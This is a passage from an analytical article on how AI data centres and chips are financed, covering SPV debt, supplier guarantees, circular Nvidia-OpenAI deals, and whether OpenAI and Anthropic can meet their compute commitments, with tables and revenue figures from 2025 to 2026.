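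Some critics go further and call the debt hidden. Nikkei, which owns the FT, put the off-balance-sheet obligations of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $1.65tn in 2026. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* compared the accounting to that of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But Nikkei's article, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, described the practice as legitimate and said that companies disclose these obligations in the notes to their accounts. Its total also included future payments for chips that suppliers had not delivered and for leases on data centres that were not yet running, and it is misleading to add these to money already borrowed. Moody's counted only leases that had not yet begun and got $662bn for the same five companies, as Fortune (2026) reported.

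Professional lenders seem to have noticed the risk. The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren argued that credit markets were penalising companies for creative financing, with Hyperion as her main example. The accusation of concealment is therefore fairly weak for any single deal, because the lenders know who the tenant is and can charge accordingly. It is stronger for the whole system, because nobody outside the funds can easily add up each fund's exposure to Oracle, OpenAI or Meta.

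### Blue Owl and the Michigan site

On 17 December 2025 the FT reported that Blue Owl would not back Oracle's next project, a $10bn data centre for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. Construction Owners' *Oracle's $10B Michigan Data Center Faces Funding Uncertainty* (2025) credits the story to Kinder and Rafe Rosner-Uddin. Their sources said that lenders had pushed for stricter lease and debt terms, which made the deal less profitable for Blue Owl than its earlier ones, and that Blue Owl was worried about delays. Blackstone had discussed stepping in but had not signed.

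Oracle replied that the developer, Related Digital, had chosen another investor from a competitive field and that talks were on schedule. Michigan Public's *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (2025) covered a similar denial from one of the companies. Oracle's statement confirmed the central fact, that Blue Owl was out. The companies disputed the reason and the FT headline's phrase "in limbo", which was fair only if the new investor might still pull out. Related Digital would not name the investor, and a person close to it said the investor was still completing its checks.

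Oracle's shares fell 5.4 per cent that day in response to the report, and its bonds had already been losing value. The Financial Times' *Oracle's $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025) put Oracle's net debt at about $105bn, including lease obligations, up from nearly $78bn a year earlier. Its total lease commitments had risen from $100bn to $248bn in three months.

### How Google's chips reach Anthropic

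Ryan McMorrow, not Kinder, wrote the FT's 2026 account of Anthropic's chip financing, *Inside Google's $200bn Wall Street finance machine for Anthropic*. The deal uses the same basic method as the Abilene deal but adds guarantees from the suppliers.

Anthropic wanted Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), but had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy them. Google and Broadcom, which develop the chips together, didn't want to own them either. Morgan Stanley helped set up an SPV that buys about $35bn of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, mostly with money from funds run by Apollo and Blackstone. The research group Epoch AI worked through the terms in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026):

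| Debt | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn (A1) | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| $24bn (A2) | 5.75 per cent | Yes | Before B |
| $4.5bn (B) | 8.5 per cent | No | After A1 and A2 |

Anthropic's lease runs for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the SPV still owed all $34.5bn and the chips sold for $15bn, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $15bn, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15bn they were owed, and the B lenders would lose their $4.5bn. Broadcom's losses are reportedly capped at $29bn. At Abilene the owners put in about a third of the cost, so the site could lose that much value before JPMorgan lost anything. The TPU debt covers nearly the whole purchase price, so its senior lenders rely far more on Broadcom's promise.

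Google provides similar support for the buildings. At Lake Mariner in New York, the cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf is building data centres with $3.2bn of debt. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them to supply Anthropic. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. People familiar with the matter told the FT that Google had backed ten such projects and could owe as much as $44bn if every lease failed. Google recorded a liability of $815m.

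The smaller of those two numbers is closer to an estimate of what the guarantees are worth than to the most Google could have to pay, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. The smaller number is less than 2 per cent of the maximum, which is reasonable only if Google is very unlikely to have to pay on most of the guarantees. Nearly all the projects depend on Anthropic, so a crisis there could trigger many of the guarantees at once. Google could also lose a large customer and part of its investment in the company.

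Epoch AI drew a more favourable conclusion, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. Lenders had committed nearly $50bn to chips and buildings for Anthropic, much of it when the lab's annualised revenue was only around $9bn, and some had accepted the B debt without any guarantee. This is good evidence that lenders will provide the money, but it is too early to say whether they priced it correctly, since Anthropic has made few of the payments.

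The guarantees make borrowing cheaper. Projects backed by Google paid a median interest rate of 7.1 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for neoclouds that use Nvidia chips, according to the FT figures in The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

### Delays and new guarantees in 2026

In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of its New Mexico site, for which Blue Owl's SPV had borrowed $18bn. Such a notice invokes a clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events are outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explained that Oracle wanted the right to delay payments if energy supply problems kept the site from opening in 2028 as planned, and was not trying to leave the project. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl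 said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments. But the loan depends on Oracle's rent, so a long delay would leave the SPV owing interest before it had much income.

Construction has gone ahead in Shackelford County, Texas, on one of Vantage's projects for Oracle and OpenAI. Ad Valorem's *Frontier Gigawatt Buildout* (2026) put the cost at more than $25bn, with the first building due in the second half of 2026 and the last by 2028. Anthropic's suppliers have also kept borrowing. Dina's *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (August 2026) described a $16bn package for another Texas site, with Google backing the senior debt.

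Lenders had become choosier by then. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Wall Street was "less eager" to keep supplying debt after Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had sold more than $300bn of bonds since the start of 2025. In December Cape Fear Advisors found that the price of AI hardware loans depended mainly on who backed them. Debt backed by Meta's contract cost about 7 per cent, while the power developer Fermi paid between 12.3 and 16.9 per cent on loans secured on turbines and other equipment.

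Nvidia may now guarantee far more debt than Google. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed one such proposal in July, and Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) described a wider plan in which Nvidia would partly back data centre debt. Cape Fear Advisors put Nvidia's financing platform at $500bn in December, but could not tell from the filings whether to count it among the completed or pending deals.

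## Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the computing power they have ordered?

The lenders and suppliers behind these data centres will get their money back only if the labs keep paying for compute. Kinder and Hammond discussed whether OpenAI could do so in the November 2025 podcast episode *What's the deal with OpenAI's deals?* The Financial Times introduced it by asking how a company losing so much money would fund $1.4tn of deals, and what systemic risks might follow, meaning the danger that one company's failure will bring down others that depend on it.

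The FT's episode notes list these questions for both reporters without identifying who answered which, so they can't be used to credit any particular argument to Kinder. They also list four FT articles as further reading, on OpenAI's network of deals, its ownership, its use of advisers and its compute costs. The FT's reporting from that autumn shows fairly clearly where the worry came from.

### What the $1.4tn measures

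In October 2025 the FT put OpenAI's deals at about $1tn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*, which summarised the FT's report, agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave would give OpenAI more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI's executives estimated that each gigawatt cost around $50bn, which gives the $1tn total. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told the FT that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". By November the FT was using totals of $1.4tn and $1.5tn.

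A sum calculated this way is the cost of building and equipping the data centres, and OpenAI does not have to pay all of it upfront. The Financial Times column *OpenAI is upping the ante massively* pointed out that partners would do some of the spending, and asked who would be "on the hook" if demand for AI disappointed.

In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4tn over eight years. He said it would end 2025 with more than $20bn of annualised revenue and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. Spread evenly, the commitments come to about $175bn a year, nearly nine times the $20bn.

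That comparison makes OpenAI's position look worse than it was, because the payments start small and grow as data centres open. Suppose OpenAI pays $35bn in the first year and the annual payment then rises by $40bn each year, which also adds up to $1.4tn. Suppose too that its revenue starts at $30bn and grows by half each year.

| Year | Compute payments | Revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
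| 1 | $35bn | $30bn | −$5bn |
| 2 | $75bn | $45bn | −$30bn |
| 3 | $115bn | $68bn | −$47bn |
| 4 | $155bn | $101bn | −$54bn |
| 5 | $195bn | $152bn | −$43bn |
| 6 | $235bn | $228bn | −$7bn |
| 7 | $275bn | $342bn | +$67bn |
| 8 | $315bn | $513bn | +$198bn |

Over the eight years, revenue slightly exceeds the cost of compute. But in the first six years OpenAI would need almost $190bn from investors or lenders, before paying its staff or anything else. In this example OpenAI can afford the contracts if growth lasts and investors or lenders cover the gap until year seven. A slowdown in year four would be much more dangerous than one in year eight, because OpenAI would still be short of money and its largest payments would still be ahead.

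Some of the $1.4tn in commitments was also conditional. The technology analyst Benedict Evans described the Nvidia and AMD deals as vendor finance, in which a supplier helps its customer to pay. Evans (2025) noted that both came with "lots of targets and tranches", so much of the buying and funding would happen only if the companies met agreed conditions. Under the AMD deal, OpenAI would buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and receive warrants (rights to buy shares) for up to 10 per cent of AMD. Unlike Google and Microsoft, OpenAI has no profits from older businesses to spend on chips.

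Outsiders could not easily tell which payments OpenAI could cut or delay. UNN's *OpenAI signed multi-year deals with Nvidia and Oracle for $1.5 trillion*, which relayed one of the FT reports on the podcast's reading list, reported critics' complaints that the companies had published few financial terms. It also reported that Altman and a few executives made the deals with almost no outside advisers.

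### Following Nvidia's money round the loop

Many of these deals involved circular financing, in which a supplier or partner funds a customer that spends the money on that supplier's products. In a New York Times guide highlighted by FlowingData (2025), Jacqueline Gu and Cade Metz explained how OpenAI received billions from technology companies and paid billions back to them for computing power. The largest deal was Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, which would use 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems.

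That is $10bn of investment for each gigawatt. Suppose that a gigawatt costs $50bn in all and that $30bn of this goes on Nvidia's equipment. The money would then move as follows:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10bn for new shares.
2. OpenAI and its partners raise another $40bn from customers, investors and lenders.
3. They pay Nvidia $30bn for equipment and spend the other $20bn on the building, power and everything else.
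4. Nvidia records $30bn of sales. It has $20bn more cash than it started with, less the cost of making the equipment, and owns $10bn of OpenAI shares.

Nvidia has in effect sold its equipment for $20bn in cash and $10bn in shares. The sale is real, and most of the money comes from outside the loop. But Nvidia's reported sales would include $10bn that no outsider had paid, and an investor who took all $30bn as evidence of demand would overestimate demand by half. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a very large customer, and its OpenAI shares would lose their value at the same time.

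Suppliers have ordinary commercial reasons to make such deals. According to The Information, Nvidia uses them to hold off competitors and secure growth, while Microsoft and Amazon want OpenAI's cloud business. When Nvidia announced its plan, another column at The Information argued that it suggested Nvidia was anxious about rivals such as Google, since a company sure of its customers would not need to pay them to buy.

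Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the $100bn plan. On 19 February 2026 the FT reported that Nvidia was close to investing $30bn instead, as part of OpenAI's next funding round. Nvidia declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal* (2026). eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) described the original framework as unfinished and the new deal as a simpler purchase of shares. Nvidia invested the $30bn in that round. The planned investment had fallen by $70bn within five months of the announcement, which is good evidence against adding up the headline sums of such deals as if they were contracts.

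Nvidia later returned to the $100bn figure, this time as credit support. In August 2026 The Information's *Nvidia $100B OpenAI Credit Support, Tesla's Radical 'Flying' Roaster* (2026) discussed this support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. As with Google's guarantees for Anthropic's data centres, lenders would provide the cash and Nvidia would pay only if something went wrong, which would probably happen when AI companies were also buying fewer chips.

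### The case for a bubble and the reply

The same week as the podcast, the FT published *‘I’m nervous’: Klarna founder challenges trillion-dollar spending on AI*, an interview with Sebastian Siemiatkowski, founder of the Swedish payments company Klarna. He owned shares in OpenAI through his family's investment company and used AI heavily at Klarna. He said that OpenAI could succeed as a company even if the investment in data centres turned out "to be not worth it". He expected models to become more efficient and so need less computing power than the industry planned to build.

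Siemiatkowski also explained how the losses could spread. Nvidia was then worth about $4.5tn, and index funds, which buy shares in each company in a market in proportion to its value, were automatically putting a large part of people's pension savings into it. If OpenAI stopped ordering, Nvidia's sales and share price would fall, and people who had never chosen to invest in AI would lose money. The FT's *How OpenAI put itself at the centre of a $1tn network* (October 2025) had described OpenAI as adding to "a growing web of financial dependencies".

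AI companies reply that they have too little compute rather than too much, and OpenAI told the FT that the shortage was the biggest constraint on its growth. If they are right, more efficient models may not reduce spending, because cheaper models could attract enough new use to fill the data centres anyway.

OpenAI stood to gain from saying this, but prices a year later supported the claim. Anthropic told investors that compute bought at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 cost "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, a premium buyers would not pay during a glut. Siemiatkowski's fear of too many data centres had not come true by late 2026, though most of the capacity he was worried about did not exist yet.

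The shortage is weaker evidence about profits. A lab can increase demand by charging less than its costs, and both labs have been cutting prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic lost about $600m of revenue between the second and third quarters to cheaper new models and contractual discounts. To make a profit, the labs need customers to pay enough to cover computing contracts signed years earlier, and a shortage in 2026 can't establish that customers will do so in 2030.

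### Anthropic's funding, which was mostly Hammond's story

Kinder doesn't seem to have been the FT's main reporter on Anthropic's fundraising. Hammond announced the FT's May 2026 scoop that Anthropic was seeking $30bn at a $900bn valuation, and he has the only byline on the FT's report of the completed deal. Nothing links Kinder by name to the FT's coverage of the earlier rounds.

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in 14 months, but its revenue grew faster:

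| Date | New money | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Over $5bn | About 37 |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Over $47bn | About 21 |
| November 2026 (flotation) | $81.3bn | About $1.5tn | $68bn (third quarter times four) | 22 |

Anthropic (2025) announced the first of these rounds. AInauten's *Anthropic raises $30bn in latest round, valuing Claude bot maker at $380bn* relayed news of the second, led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the hedge fund Coatue. Hammond's *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation* reported that the third valued the company at $900bn before the new money. That matched the valuation in his earlier scoop, but Anthropic raised more than twice the amount he had first reported. The revenue figure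 for May comes from The European's *Claude maker Anthropic valued at nearly $1tn after record AI funding round*.

Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the range it had proposed, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The valuation of about $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have the right to acquire later. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the sum raised a record, ahead of the $75bn that SpaceX had raised in June. Investors were still willing to fund an AI lab while they were selling other shares. Anthropic's shares closed just above $97 on their first day, 19 November, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

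### What the accounts showed in late 2026

To sell its shares Anthropic had to publish accounts, so outsiders could examine its ability to pay in far more detail than they could OpenAI's in 2025. OpenAI was still private, and its results reached the press through investors and documents. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, compared the two companies' third quarters:

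| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $17bn |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50 per cent | About 47 per cent |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 per cent | 15 per cent |
| The same margin a quarter earlier | −150 per cent | 19 per cent |

The adjusted operating margin is profit from running the business as a share of revenue, excluding certain costs. Anthropic excludes pay in shares and some charitable charges. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

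Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567m, after a profit of $974m in the second quarter. It mainly blamed the expensive short-term compute, but it also recorded $2bn of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without these charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3bn, but is a poor guide to whether it can pay its bills. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

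Anthropic's commitments matter more. It had promised to spend $895.4bn, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. In late 2025, Altman's $1.4tn equalled 70 years of OpenAI's revenue. Only $70bn of Anthropic's total falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September the company had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the flotation added to that. Anthropic can therefore pay for the coming year's compute even if its growth stops.

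Paying for compute in later years depends on continued growth. Another $150bn to $175bn of estimated compute payments lies outside the stated total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Long contracts will lower Anthropic's costs by replacing the short-term compute that hurt its third-quarter results, but they also prevent it from buying less if sales disappoint. Its quarterly revenue growth had already slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Even the slower rate would more than quadruple revenue if it lasted a year, so Anthropic doesn't need to grow nearly that fast for long to meet its contracts.

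OpenAI was growing too. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for its recent models and business products. OpenAI told investors it had ended September with roughly $50bn of annualised revenue. If the $1.4tn still stood, the average per year would be three and a half times OpenAI's annualised revenue, down from nearly nine times.

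If the $50bn is September's revenue multiplied by 12, OpenAI earned about $4.2bn that month and only $2.9bn on average in July and August. Either sales jumped very sharply at the end of the quarter or OpenAI calculated the number more generously. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, noted that the $50bn was also $20bn less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, but the higher number seems to have been a forecast for the end of the year, in which case the two don't conflict.

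OpenAI's costs are the larger problem. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1bn to $10.9bn even as its margin improved. Revenue rose by $3.3bn between the two quarters and adjusted costs by about $4.1bn, so each extra dollar of sales came with roughly $1.24 of extra spending. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI would lose about $44bn in a year, and the $122bn it raised in the spring would last less than three years. This is a rough estimate, because an operating loss differs from cash burn and $35bn of the money depended on conditions that Amazon had set. But it means OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, still needed new money from investors to pay for the compute it was already using.
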